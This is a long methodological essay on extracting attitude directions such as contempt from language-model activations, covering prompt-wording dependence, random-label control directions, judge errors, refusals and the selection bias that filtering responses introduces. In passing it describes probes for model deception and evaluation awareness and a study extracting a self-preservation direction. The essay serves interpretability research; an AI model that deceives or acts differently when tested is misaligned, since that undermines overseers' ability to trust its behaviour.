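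The researchers traced most of the unwanted shift to the model attending directly to the description of the person's attitude to risk while comparing the options. Blocking that attention reduced the shift by 72.1 to 87.8%, but it also removed nearly all of the intended effect, leaving about 3% on average. A stated color preference adds a signal strong enough to outweigh the influence of risk, while a statement of neutrality adds no such signal. Rewording the neutral statement, explicitly limiting its scope and adding a detailed life story did not consistently help.

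These experiments used forced choices by simulated people, so the percentages can't be applied to contempt in free text. They still give the team a reason to specify a value for each rival property instead of asking the model not to change it. Both instructions could say "Write formally, in about 120 words." However, stating a preference can also weaken the intended effect. With one model, Qwen3-32B, the effect of risk preference fell to 82% of its original size when the prompt stated one of the two preferences. Formal wording might also make the responses less contemptuous, so the team would have to score contempt again. The team would also have a direction for *formal* contempt, which may not detect an insult in slang.

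Ren and colleagues also measured the intended effect alongside the unwanted one throughout. The invented study should do the same, because if it measured only length, formality and anger, a contempt instruction that the model ignored would leave all three unchanged and so look perfectly selective.

### How much of a direction comes from the wording

Even if the responses match on every property the team scored, the direction may depend on how the team worded its instructions. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this dependence for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness isn't an attitude, but researchers look for it with the same difference-of-means method.

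Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, then put the same task text inside all 36 combinations. Each combination gave one direction in each of ten models. Noël compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine was 0.9995 between two directions built from the same wording with different tasks, and 0.37 between directions built from different wordings.

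Even 0.37 somewhat overstates how similar the directions are, because some of the pairs shared one of their two framings. Noël also divided the variance of the directions into a part common to all wordings (27.3%), a part specific to the test framing (39.9%) and a part specific to the ordinary framing (31.5%). These figures imply that two directions with no framing in common would have a cosine of only about 0.27.

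Wording could reverse a conclusion. In four models from one family, the evaluation-awareness score rose with model size under one pair of framings (a correlation of 0.94) and fell under another (−0.82), although both pairs used the same test framing. Over all 36 combinations, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. If the team in the invented study compared contempt across several models using a single pair of instructions, its ranking of them might depend just as heavily on the phrasing.

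Noël's figures may overstate the problem for the invented study, because Noël averaged activations over the prompt, which contains the wording itself, while the team averages over the response. Using only the prompt's last token gave nearly the same result (0.35), so the number of words in the framing does not explain the disagreement, but a response of 100 words or more could still dilute the framing's influence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also found large differences between steering directions built from the same data with different prompt templates, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. Their overall steering effects were similar, so a successful steering test would not have revealed the disagreement.

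### Many wordings and a control direction

Adding scenarios doesn't solve this problem. In Noël's data, a single task was enough to recover a wording's direction almost exactly (a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set). More wordings do help, because whatever is peculiar to each one tends to average out. If a share $c$ of the variance is common to all wordings, two directions that each average over $k$ different wordings per pole should have a cosine of roughly

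$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)/k}$$

With Noël's $c = 0.273$, this gives 0.65 for five wordings per pole and 0.79 for ten. The five pairs of instructions per trait in *The Assistant Axis* are a reasonable start, but possibly too few. The invented study could use ten contempt instructions and ten respect instructions, each on ten scenarios, which requires no more responses than before. It should then build a direction from each half of the wordings and report the cosine between the two directions, to show how much the result depends on phrasing. With so few scenarios per wording, it should also rotate which scenarios each wording is used on, or differences between scenarios will look like differences between wordings.

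Noël estimates that comparing models with a conventional level of reliability would take about nine wordings if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. With the differences Noël measured in the main set of four models, no number of wordings would have been enough.

At least one instruction, such as "You consider this person beneath you," should avoid the word "contempt" and related words. The team can build the direction without it, then test whether the direction still separates the responses the model writes under that instruction.

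A second safeguard is a control direction with no content. Noël builds one by keeping the whole procedure and randomizing only the labels:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i \in \{-1, +1\}$$

In the invented study, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the contemptuous and respectful responses to scenario $i$, and a coin toss sets each $s_i$. About half the differences then point the wrong way, so whatever distinguishes contempt from respect mostly cancels. The team repeats this a few hundred times and compares the real direction's score with the range of control scores.

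The control matters because a meaningless direction can also score well. Noël computed control scores for four models with published evaluation-awareness scores, using two prompt formats. The control scores were 70 to 116% of the published ones, and were higher in two of the eight comparisons. One reason is that the published score comes from the layer that separates the texts best, regardless of which set of texts scores higher, so it is above zero even by chance. The test texts also differed so much in their surface features that a classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

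However, a direction can beat this control without encoding the attitude. If contemptuous responses are consistently shorter, randomizing the labels cancels the difference in length along with the difference in contempt, so a direction that encoded only length would still do better than the controls. To rule that out, the team needs a contrast that varies the other property but not the attitude. For example, it could ask the model for brief and long answers, with no instruction about attitude, and check whether the contempt direction separates those too.

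### Whose attitude the direction represents

A text can *depict* contempt, as when the model writes a scene in which a critic sneers at a young author, or *enact* it, as when the model sneers at a user who sent it a story. A judge can usually tell these apart, but a single direction in the model's activations may represent both.

This check is important for the emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because they came from emotion depicted in stories about characters. To make the directions more selective, the researchers banned emotion words, read a sample of the stories, and removed components that appeared in emotionally neutral text.

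van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, followed the same approach in two open-weight models and describe the removal step in detail. They recorded activations for 40 neutral stories and found the main directions $p_k$ along which those stories differed, keeping enough of them to explain half the variance. They then subtracted these from the average activation $u_e$ for each emotion:

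$$v_e = u_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (u_e \cdot p_k)\,p_k$$

This removes variation that also occurs among neutral stories, which might include differences in sentence length or genre. It may not remove features that accompany the emotion, such as frightened characters usually being alone at night. It may also remove part of the target if the neutral texts vary along it. In the invented study, replies to the 100 scenarios without any instruction about attitude probably vary in warmth, and removing that variation could also remove some of the contrast between contempt and respect.

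The content of the stories still mattered after this step. van der Ben and colleagues gave both models two sets of stories, one written by each model. With either set, the directions were arranged largely by how pleasant people rate the emotions (peak correlations of 0.72 to 0.83). Their arrangement by arousal, or how agitated the emotion is, depended on which model wrote the stories. The peak correlation with human ratings was 0.41 or 0.45 with Gemma's stories, and 0.21 or less with Apertus's. This held for both models, so the difference seems to lie in the text. The researchers suspect that Gemma wrote more physical signs of arousal, but they did not analyze the content. Reading a few stories per emotion might well miss such a difference, since every story could express its emotion correctly while the set conveyed little agitation.

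When Sofroniew and colleagues varied only the Tylenol dose in their template, the direction for "afraid" became more active as the dose rose to a dangerous level. This is strong evidence of selectivity, but it doesn't show whose fear the direction represents. The user in the template sounds calm, so the model might be representing the danger of the situation, the fear a person ought to feel, or the alarm that would suit its own reply.

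This ambiguity fits the researchers' conclusion that the directions represent whichever emotion is relevant at the current point in the text and do not persistently track any one entity. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarizes a related finding that the model represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. The representations for the present speaker overlap with the directions from third-person stories. Because the present speaker changes with each turn, a representation of that speaker's anger can apply to the user during the user's message and to the assistant during the reply.

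Other work suggests that the directions do not depend on the assistant persona. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applied the same method to Gemma 2 27B before any assistant training and recovered the arrangement of the emotions. The researchers therefore attribute this arrangement to pretraining. An assistant could still use the same representations when it writes.

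Depicted and enacted attitudes may also share much of their representation. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* extracted one direction for evil from descriptions of a character and another from dialogue. When used to steer new dialogue, the direction from descriptions raised the evilness score by 21.5 points and the one from dialogue raised it by 18.8. Steering is therefore a poor way to tell depicted and enacted attitudes apart, since a direction learned from depiction can also change what a character says. However, these were base models, and a line of dialogue for an invented character is still partly a depiction.

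In the invented study, a high reading during a reply is evidence that contempt is relevant to what the model is writing at that point, but not that the assistant itself has contempt for this user. The team can make the claim more precise by adding two sets of responses. In one, the assistant politely writes a scene full of contempt at the user's request. In the other, it shows contempt for someone the user mentions while treating the user well. If the direction is as active in both sets as in the original contempt responses, it represents contempt in general. If it is much less active, that is some evidence that the direction is specific to contempt toward the user.

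### Separating the instruction from the state

To find out how much of the direction comes from the instruction in the model's context, the team can delete the instruction, run the model on the scenario and the finished response again, and record the new activations. Martorell and Bianchi did this when they validated their probes.

The opposite test keeps the response and changes the instruction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) used it to build probes for deception. The researchers supplied the same factual statement as the model's answer, once after a prompt to be honest and once after a prompt to be dishonest, and trained a classifier to tell from the activations which prompt the model had been given. Because the answer was identical in both cases, any difference in its activations had to come from the prompt. They left out the last five tokens of the answer so that the classifier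 could not rely on whether the statement was true.

The invented study can combine the two tests. Let $h(c, C)$ be the average activation over a contemptuous response $c$ read with the contempt instruction $C$, and $h(r, R)$ the same for a respectful response and its instruction. The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the model reads the response with no instruction. Then

$$h(c,C) - h(r,R) = \underbrace{[h(c,C) - h(c,\varnothing)]}_{\text{contempt instruction}} + \underbrace{[h(c,\varnothing) - h(r,\varnothing)]}_{\text{text}} + \underbrace{[h(r,\varnothing) - h(r,R)]}_{\text{respect instruction}}$$

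The team can project each part onto the direction it found. If the whole difference has a length of 10 and the three parts contribute 2, 7 and 1, most of the direction reflects what the model wrote. If they contribute 6, 1 and 3, the team has mainly found a direction for its own instructions, even if the responses are very contemptuous.

The team can also test polite replies written under the contempt instruction. These may score fairly high on the contempt direction while the instruction is present. If their scores fall to the level of the respectful replies when the team deletes the instruction, the earlier scores came from the instruction.

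The text part reflects differences in length, formality and anger as well as contempt. The instruction parts are ambiguous too. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* interprets the effect of the prompt as the model's intent, but it could also be a trace of the prompt's wording. Testing several wordings can help decide between these explanations. A common state is plausible if very different contempt instructions change the activations over the same response in the same way, while wording is the better explanation if each changes them differently. Deleting an instruction also leaves the model with an unexplained insult in its own earlier reply, which may affect the activations in ways unrelated to contempt.

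The team can also remove the instruction and steer with the direction instead. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared the two methods by giving models the same text as a system prompt and as a steering vector extracted from it. Relative to its effect on self-reports, prompting affected behavior somewhat more than steering did. The paper's explanation is that a prompt partly tells the model what to do, while a vector adds no text about the task. The difference was small and was statistically significant only when three families of methods were pooled. Only steering ever moved behavior the opposite way from what was intended.

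The team should therefore score the steered responses for every property in its table. If the direction makes replies to the short-story writer more contemptuous but leaves their length and anger almost unchanged, it is much more selective than the prompts that produced it. If the replies also become shorter and angrier, the direction probably contains those properties too, and calling it "contempt" would be misleading.

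## What to do with failed and ambiguous items

After the judge scores all 200 responses, the team in the invented study applies its pass rule. All 100 responses written under the respect instruction pass. Of the 100 written under the contempt instruction, 60 score at least 70 and pass. The 25 polite answers score between 30 and 70 and are ambiguous, and the 15 refusals score below 30 and fail.

The rule required 80 passes at each pole, so the team has to report that the contempt instruction did not meet it, and any direction the team builds from this run is exploratory. The team also has to decide what to do with the 40 items that did not pass. A team with 85 passes would meet the requirement but would still have to decide what to do with the other 15 items.

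### Why an item failed

A score of 45 doesn't show what went wrong, so someone has to read the 40 responses. Different problems need different remedies.

A judge can identify refusals if it has a way to report them. On a scale that runs only from respectful to contemptuous, a reply that declines to belittle the user is hard to tell from an ordinary respectful answer. *The Assistant Axis* used a judge that graded role-play from 0 to 3: 0 if the model refused, 1 if it said it could not be the character but could still help, 2 if it identified itself as an AI but showed some attributes of the role, and 3 if it played the role fully. For traits, the judge could return "REFUSAL" in place of a score. If the model objects to the instruction, new scenarios are unlikely to help, and the team should try another way of eliciting the attitude, such as asking it to play a character.

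A neutral answer may mean the instruction was too weak. The team can compare it with the answer to the same scenario in the control run, which had no instruction about attitude. If the two score about the same, the instruction needs stronger wording.

If the response is clearly more respectful than the control, the contempt instruction had the opposite effect. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), a version of *Alignment Backfire*, describes a reversal of this kind in groups of ten simulated agents. Giving more of the agents a safety instruction lowered an index of harmful group behaviour by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. The team should not reuse a reversed response as a respect example, however respectful it sounds, because the model wrote it with the contempt instruction in its context and traces of that instruction would enter the respect average.

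Some responses are hostile in the wrong way. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 fictional characters and used a language model to score how faithful the portrayals were. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, and models often replaced subtle malice with open aggression. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a rival king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote this as a shouting match with insults and threats, while GLM-4.6 had the two probe each other for weaknesses.

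Anger could replace contempt in the same way. Asking for specific behaviour, such as brief and unimpressed replies, might help. Switching between "you are" and "you are playing" the character, or having the model reason before answering, probably won't help. In the villain study, the wording made almost no difference, and reasoning made the portrayals very slightly worse.

The judge may also have misread a response that does show contempt. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) describes a sarcasm detector that classified this remark as sincere: "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness." One component rated the literal meaning as strongly positive, another rated praise as socially expected, and a third found little sign of sarcastic intent. Because the components agreed, nothing marked the remark as doubtful. A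 wide spread in the judge's scores will therefore reveal only some of the sarcasm, so the team also has to read responses that the judge confidently scored as polite. Whoever reads them should not know the instruction and should also check a sample of the passes. Correcting only the failures would raise the pass count even if the judge had wrongly passed just as many responses.

Even a careful reader sometimes can't settle on one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares asking raters for a single option with letting them mark every option they find reasonable. When the rating task is underspecified, the single choice captures less information. A judge might score an ambiguous response and a neutral one both at 50, but a rater who can mark several options can distinguish them by marking both "contemptuous" and "respectful" for the ambiguous response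 and only "neither" for the neutral one.

Finally, the scenario may be at fault. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists calling on skills outside what the test is meant to measure as one way a question can be bad. Test designers look for bad questions by checking whether those who do well on the rest of the test also do well on the question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applied this check to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test for language models. One question separated strong models from weak ones well (index 0.84). Two others had values near zero or below, because some models that did well elsewhere did worse on them. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) also uses response patterns to flag questions, but leaves experts to decide whether the flagged questions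 are bad.

In the invented study, ten wordings of the contempt instruction could take the place of the test-takers. If a scenario fails under wordings that work for almost every other scenario, the team should check whether a response to it could express contempt at all. A single failed response isn't enough to show that the scenario is at fault, since the failure may be due to chance.

### What each option leaves for analysis

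Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists four ways to handle refusals: exclude them, impute a value, retry, or code them as a category. The choice can change the results, and researchers can easily adjust it after seeing them, so Vaccaro wants them to choose a method in advance. To illustrate, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the pull that an irrelevant number exerts on an estimate. The versions differed in model, prompt, treatment of outliers and other choices, and the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

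The main options leave the invented study with these responses:

| Option | Contempt | Respect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100 | 100 | 40 responses in the contempt set did not pass |
| Drop the response | 60 | 100 | The two sets cover different scenarios |
| Drop the pair | 60 | 60 | Loses 40 valid respect responses |
| Drop the scenario | 60 | 60 | Also loses the control responses |
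| Keep ambiguous items as a class | 60, plus 25 ambiguous | 100 | The class may mix several problems |
| Sample again, up to ten times | about 86 | 100 | Adds unusual responses and judge errors |
| Rewrite the 40 scenarios once | about 84 | 100 | The count rises even if the rewriting does nothing |

The last two rows are estimates. The estimate for rewriting assumes that new scenarios pass 60% of the time, like the old ones. Replacing the 40 failures then adds 24 passes and brings the total to 84, above the study's minimum of 80. But the team has tried 140 scenarios, so the true pass rate is still 60%. Rewriting makes sense when a scenario has an identifiable fault, but the team has to run the new version in every condition and still count the old one among the scenarios tried.

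Keeping every item is right when the aim is to measure what a prompt does. Fukui also tested an instruction meant to counteract the harmful group behaviour. The agents that received it became the main source of that behaviour, and Fukui reported this as a finding. Excluding the groups in which an instruction backfired would have hidden the main results. When the aim is to find a direction for contempt, keeping every item mislabels refusals and polite answers, but the results from the full set are still worth reporting as a comparison.

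Dropping only the failed responses can leave the contempt and respect sets with different mixes of scenarios. Suppose the respect responses pass in all 100 scenarios, but the contempt responses pass in only 60, including 28 of the 35 where a user repeats a mistake and 22 of the 40 where a user shares their own work. Repeated mistakes would then make up 47% of the contempt set and 35% of the respect set, and the direction computed from the two sets would partly reflect that difference. Dropping both responses to a scenario when either one fails keeps the scenarios the same in both sets.

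When a scenario has one response per pole, dropping the pair and dropping the scenario differ only in what happens to the control run. When it has ten per pole and one contempt response fails, dropping the pair removes two responses, while dropping the scenario removes all 20. Removing all 20 is reasonable if the scenario is faulty but wasteful if only one response is bad.

If the team puts ambiguous items in a separate class, it can use them later, for example to test whether a direction built from clear cases places them in between. The team should keep neutral answers apart from sarcastic ones, because a class that mixes them would have no clear meaning. The 15 refusals could form another class, which would help the team check how much its contempt direction resembles refusal.

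Keeping only items that pass several checks at once, such as contempt, coherence and a second judge's approval, may exclude some that do show the attitude. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, reanalysed an experiment in which people read ten tips for spotting false news and answered three comprehension questions. About 82% answered each question correctly at the first attempt, but only 66% got all three right. After allowing for errors in the questions, Nakamura and Imai estimated that the tips had worked as intended on more than 66%, so requiring three correct answers had misclassified some people who understood the advice.

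The method needs three checks whose errors are unrelated once the person's true state and background are taken into account. Judge models often make the same mistakes, so three judges would probably not meet this condition. The method also estimates how many people a treatment reached without identifying which ones, so the team could not use it to choose which responses to average.

For the invented study, the best main approach is to drop pairs. The team should also remove any faulty scenario from every condition, and record ambiguous responses and refusals as separate classes.

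### Why sampling until something passes is a problem

Rerunning an item does little harm when the failure is technical. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) provides a preregistration template with a field for exclusions, where researchers define an invalid output, such as one that a program can't parse. They might allow one rerun with identical settings, then drop the item or impute a value if it fails again. They also set a failure rate above which they abandon the model. If a prompt is meant to elicit contempt, an empty response is little evidence either way, but a polite response is a result, and replacing it changes what the sample represents.

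Suppose the model answers the short-story writer with a response that passes one time in ten. Sampling until something passes takes ten attempts on average. If $p(y)$ is the model's probability of writing response $y$, the accepted responses have the distribution

$$q(y) = \begin{cases} p(y)/0.10 & \text{if } y \text{ passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each passing response becomes ten times as likely as before, and the other 90% of what the model would have written disappears. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) derives the size of this change, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

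$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\ln A$$

$A$ is the share of an item's responses that pass. The divergence is 2.30 when one response in ten passes and 0.11 when nine in ten pass.

The few responses that pass may share something besides the attitude. For example, the model may sneer at the writer only when it first announces that it will play a harsh critic. Every accepted response would then include that role-play, and the activations would reflect it.

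Repeated sampling also collects the judge's mistakes. Take a good judge, with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. If 10% of responses pass, the correction for judge error gives the share that are truly contemptuous:

$$\theta = \frac{0.10 - 0.05}{0.95 - 0.05} \approx 0.056$$

Out of 1,000 responses, the judge would correctly pass about 53 that show contempt and mistakenly pass about 47 that don't, so nearly half of the accepted responses would be mistakes. For an item that passes nine times in ten, only about 0.3% of the accepted responses would be mistakes.

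If each of the 40 unsuccessful items had a one-in-ten chance of passing per attempt, about 26 of them would pass at least once in ten more attempts, since $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. The contempt pole would then have 86 passes and meet the minimum of 80. But the instruction would work no better than before, and about 12 of the 26 new passes would be judge errors.

It is safer to draw the same fixed number of responses for every scenario at both poles, as Geng and colleagues did. Filtering a fixed batch still selects unusual responses, but the team can see when only one in ten passed and exclude the scenario under a rule set in advance, such as requiring at least half to pass.

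### Three published rules

*The Assistant Axis* separates partial successes from full ones and requires at least ten responses for each vector. The role "robot" could therefore produce a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot" vector. The 275 roles could have produced 550 vectors, but each of the three models produced between 377 and 463. A missing vector doesn't always mean that the prompts failed, because a role that the model always plays fully has no partial responses to average.

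This rule keeps the partial cases separate from the full ones. The researchers used only the full vectors to compute the axis that separates the assistant from other characters. But ten responses are less than 1% of a role's 1,200, so a vector could be based on the same kind of rare response that repeated sampling selects.

Geng and colleagues' rule, with cutoffs of 30 and 70, produces a clear contrast. But it discards ambiguous responses along with the failures, and it doesn't keep the two poles matched by scenario.

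In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) kept or dropped answers in pairs, one from each pole, and used a single cutoff with no ambiguous zone. They studied altruism in the model Qwen 2.5-7B, using 50 moral dilemmas written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model answered each dilemma under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 100. The researchers kept a pair only if the answer under the altruistic instruction scored at least 50 and the answer under the self-interested instruction scored below 50. Where they describe this rule, they don't say how many pairs it removed.

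The rules differ most on weak contrasts. The table shows each rule's result for four invented pairs of scores. The column for *The Assistant Axis* uses that paper's rule for traits, a gap of at least 50 points, because its role grades are not scores.

| Contempt score / respect score | Geng and colleagues | Sun and Zhang | *The Assistant Axis* (traits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 / 15 | Keep both | Keep pair | Keep pair |
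| 75 / 45 | Keep contempt only | Keep pair | Drop pair |
| 60 / 5 | Keep respect only | Keep pair | Keep pair |
| 51 / 49 | Drop both | Keep pair | Drop pair |

Under the rule with no ambiguous zone, a pair that scores 51 and 49 counts as much as one that scores 85 and 15. If ten of the 25 ambiguous contempt responses in the invented study scored 50 or more, this rule would keep 70 pairs instead of 60.

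The meaning of the scale matters as well as the cutoff. On Sun and Zhang's scale, 0 means that altruism is absent, so an answer that is neither altruistic nor selfish could serve as a negative example. When the model later played economic games, its responses without instructions had largely the same ratings and activation scores as its responses under the self-interest instructions. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that selfishness may not be the direct opposite of altruism in the activations.

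Steering was also lopsided. In a game where the model could give away up to $100, adding the direction raised the average gift from $15 to $55. Subtracting it had weaker and less consistent effects, and strong subtraction even increased the gifts. An ambiguous zone would not have kept neutral answers out of the negative set, because they could score close to 0. A scale from selfish to altruistic would have made them easier to detect.

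### A record to publish

The team should publish enough for someone else to redo its exclusions. It should start with counts by condition, scenario type and reason. For the contempt instruction, the invented record might look like this:

| Scenario type | Total | Passed | Neutral | Sarcasm the judge missed | Faulty scenario | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User shares own work | 40 | 22 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
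| User repeats a mistake | 35 | 28 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| User asks for routine help | 25 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 17 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

For the respect instruction, the record would show 100 passes. The table shows that two thirds of the 15 refusals came from scenarios in which users shared their own work, which the total alone would not show. It also shows that four of the 25 apparently polite answers were sarcastic. These four stay out of the 60 unless the rule allowed human readers to overrule the judge.

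The team should then report the rule itself, including the cutoffs, the minimum for each pole, the number of attempts per item, and the judge's version and prompt. It should give the date it fixed each part and say whether it had already seen any scores or activations. If it changed a cutoff later, it should report the counts under both the old and new cutoffs. Vaccaro also asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development.

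The record should also include the excluded responses, with their scenarios, instructions, scores and activations. Geng and colleagues released their code and processed data, but they saved activations only for responses that passed their filter, so they could test stricter cutoffs but not a looser one or no filter. Activations for all 300 responses on each of their 402 scales, at 3,584 numbers per response for the layer they analysed, would fit in less than a gigabyte at 16 bits per number.

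## How filtering changes what is found inside the model

The team in the invented study used the same 100 scenarios to elicit respect and contempt so that differences between scenarios would cancel. Removing the 40 contempt responses that did not pass can undo this, because the remaining 60 may come from a different mix of scenarios than the 100 respect responses. The direction then reflects not only contempt but also anything else that is more common in one set than in the other. This is selection bias, and it can add more error than the filter removes.

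### The size of the bias

Suppose 50 of the scenarios are fictional and 50 are everyday. In a fictional scenario, the user writes as a character in a story, such as an apprentice showing a wizard a spoiled potion. In an everyday one, the user has broken a spreadsheet. The model's activations will differ between the two types at either pole, because the topics and vocabulary differ. A simple model of the average activation over response $i$ is

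$$h_i = a + t_i\,d + u_i\,b + e_i$$

Here $t_i$ is 1 for a contemptuous response and 0 for a respectful one, and $u_i$ is 1 for a fictional scenario and 0 for an everyday one. The vector $d$ is the effect of contempt, which the team wants to find. The vector $b$ is the effect of fiction, $a$ is a constant, and $e_i$ is everything else about the response. Subtracting the mean of the kept respect responses from the mean of the kept contempt responses gives

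$$v = d + b\,(\bar u_C - \bar u_R) + (\bar e_C - \bar e_R)$$

where $\bar u_C$ and $\bar u_R$ are the shares of fictional scenarios in the two kept sets. If the shares are equal, the fiction term is zero. If they differ, the direction contains that fraction of $b$, and collecting more responses doesn't help.

Now suppose the model is more willing to belittle a character than a real user. Contempt passes in 90% of the fictional scenarios and 30% of the everyday ones, which leaves 45 fictional and 15 everyday responses. The kept contempt set is 75% fictional. Respect passes everywhere, so the respect set is 50% fictional, and

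$$v = d + 0.25\,b$$

The "contempt" direction now includes a quarter of the fiction direction. This can easily happen when a filter applies to only one pole. For example, *Survive at All Costs* (2026), which extracted a direction for self-preservation, required responses to the positive prompts to score above 50 but mentions no requirement for the negative ones.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, derive the same kind of expression for experiments on people. In their expression, $u$ is a characteristic the researchers may not have measured, such as social class. The bias is the effect of $u$ on the outcome times the difference in the average of $u$ between the groups. They point out that this bias can have either sign and any size.

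The researchers also ran an experiment in which filtering reversed a result. About 1,200 people read a short biography of a state supreme court judge, and half of them read a version that also said Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. The addition lowered support for keeping the judge by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who placed the judge within one point of their own politics, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. The addition had made the judge look more conservative, so the people in this subgroup who read it were more conservative than those who didn't, even though the researchers had assigned the biographies at random.

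### Equal pass rates can hide a larger bias

The respect instruction might also fail if the model plays its wizards as gruff even when told to be respectful. Suppose respect passes in 30% of the fictional scenarios and 90% of the everyday ones. Contempt and respect now both have a pass rate of 60%, but the contempt set is 75% fictional and the respect set is 25% fictional. The gap has doubled to 50 points, so the difference between the two sets includes half of the fiction direction.

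The damage depends on how large the effect of fiction is compared with the effect of contempt. If the two effects are perpendicular, the cosine between the team's direction and the true contempt direction is:

| Length of fiction effect relative to contempt effect | 25-point gap | 50-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Twice as long | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Four times as long | 0.71 | 0.45 |

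A test of the overall pass rates would miss the problem. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) ran the same 1,000 questionnaire items under several instructions and used McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose result changes between two conditions and checks whether the changes go mostly one way. If passing at one pole is unrelated to passing at the other within each scenario type, about 33 of the invented scenarios pass only under contempt and about 33 only under respect, so McNemar's test would find no difference overall. But the split within the fictional scenarios is about 32 to 2, so the team should run the test separately for each type.

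Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) prove the general point in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*. They found 59 articles and 36 dissertations in which researchers had dropped people after a manipulation check or a similar measure. Researchers who do this naturally aim to learn the treatment's effect on people who would pass the check under *every* treatment. But the people who pass under one treatment include some who would have failed under another, and researchers can't tell the two groups apart.

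Their proof uses an imaginary population with three equally common types of people. One type passes only under treatment 1, another only under treatment 2, and the last under both. The treatment affects nobody's outcome. People who pass only under treatment 2 always have an outcome of 1, and everyone else always has 0. Two thirds of people pass under each treatment, but the average outcome among those who pass is one half under treatment 2 and zero under treatment 1. A researcher who dropped the people who failed would therefore wrongly report a substantial effect.

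Aronow and colleagues also repeated a published survey experiment on nuclear weapons, recruiting 2,733 people online. Participants read about a possible strike on a terrorist weapons laboratory. A nuclear strike was 90% effective, and a conventional strike was 90%, 70% or 45% effective, depending on the version. As a check, participants then said whether the nuclear option was equally effective, moderately more effective or much more effective. The original researchers had dropped everyone who answered wrongly, but Aronow's team kept surveying these people so it could compare results with and without them.

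The failure rates in the 90% and 45% versions were nearly the same, at 6.4% and 7.5%. But women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the 90% version and 63.7% in the 45% version. The two groups also differed in party, religion, region and race. Both groups were small, probably around 40 people each, but a difference of almost 39 points in the share of women is unlikely to be chance.

Dropping the people who failed the check also changed the result, this time by hiding part of an effect rather than creating one, as it did in the imaginary population. Without them, support for a nuclear strike was higher in the 45% version than in the 70% version. With everyone included, support was practically the same in both versions, because those who failed the check had read a moderate disadvantage as a large one. The full sample therefore gives stronger support to the original study's argument that the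 public does not firmly reject the use of nuclear weapons.

### When the check measures something that was already there

A check can also select people for what they believed before the experiment. In *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results*, Varaine (2022) gave participants a fictional news story about either economic decline or prosperity, then checked their attention by asking which of the two it had described. The answers reflected what participants already thought about the economy, so dropping those who failed would tend to leave more pessimists in the decline group and more optimists in the prosperity group. A difference between the groups could then come from these earlier beliefs, even if the story had changed nobody's mind. Varaine concludes that dropping participants in this case confirmed a hypothesis that is probably false.

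The judge in the invented study could make a similar selection. The model replies to some scenarios coolly and briskly even without an instruction about attitude, and the contempt instruction may need to change such a reply only slightly for it to pass the cutoff. Scenarios that usually get a warm reply will fail more often. The contempt set would then contain too many scenarios that get brisk replies, and the direction would partly represent that type of scenario.

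The team can check for this with its neutral control run. If the neutral replies average 20 on the contempt scale over all 100 scenarios but 27 over the 60 whose contempt replies passed the filter, the filter has selected scenarios where the model's usual tone is more contemptuous. Researchers who study people can rarely measure $u$ this directly.

Such a comparison can miss a real difference. Montgomery and colleagues warn that a nonsignificant test doesn't establish that two groups are balanced. For example, if 60% of 60 contempt responses and 50% of 100 respect responses were fictional, a standard test would not find a significant difference. The resulting direction would still include a tenth of the fiction direction. If the full effect of fiction were four times as long as the effect of contempt, the fiction part would be 40% as long as the contempt part.

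### Bounds on the effect

Aronow and colleagues show how far off a filtered estimate could be. For people who would pass under every treatment, they calculate the highest and lowest average outcomes that fit the data. With two treatments, the share of passing responses that they trim under treatment $z$ is

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{fail under the other treatment})}{\Pr(\text{pass under } z)}$$

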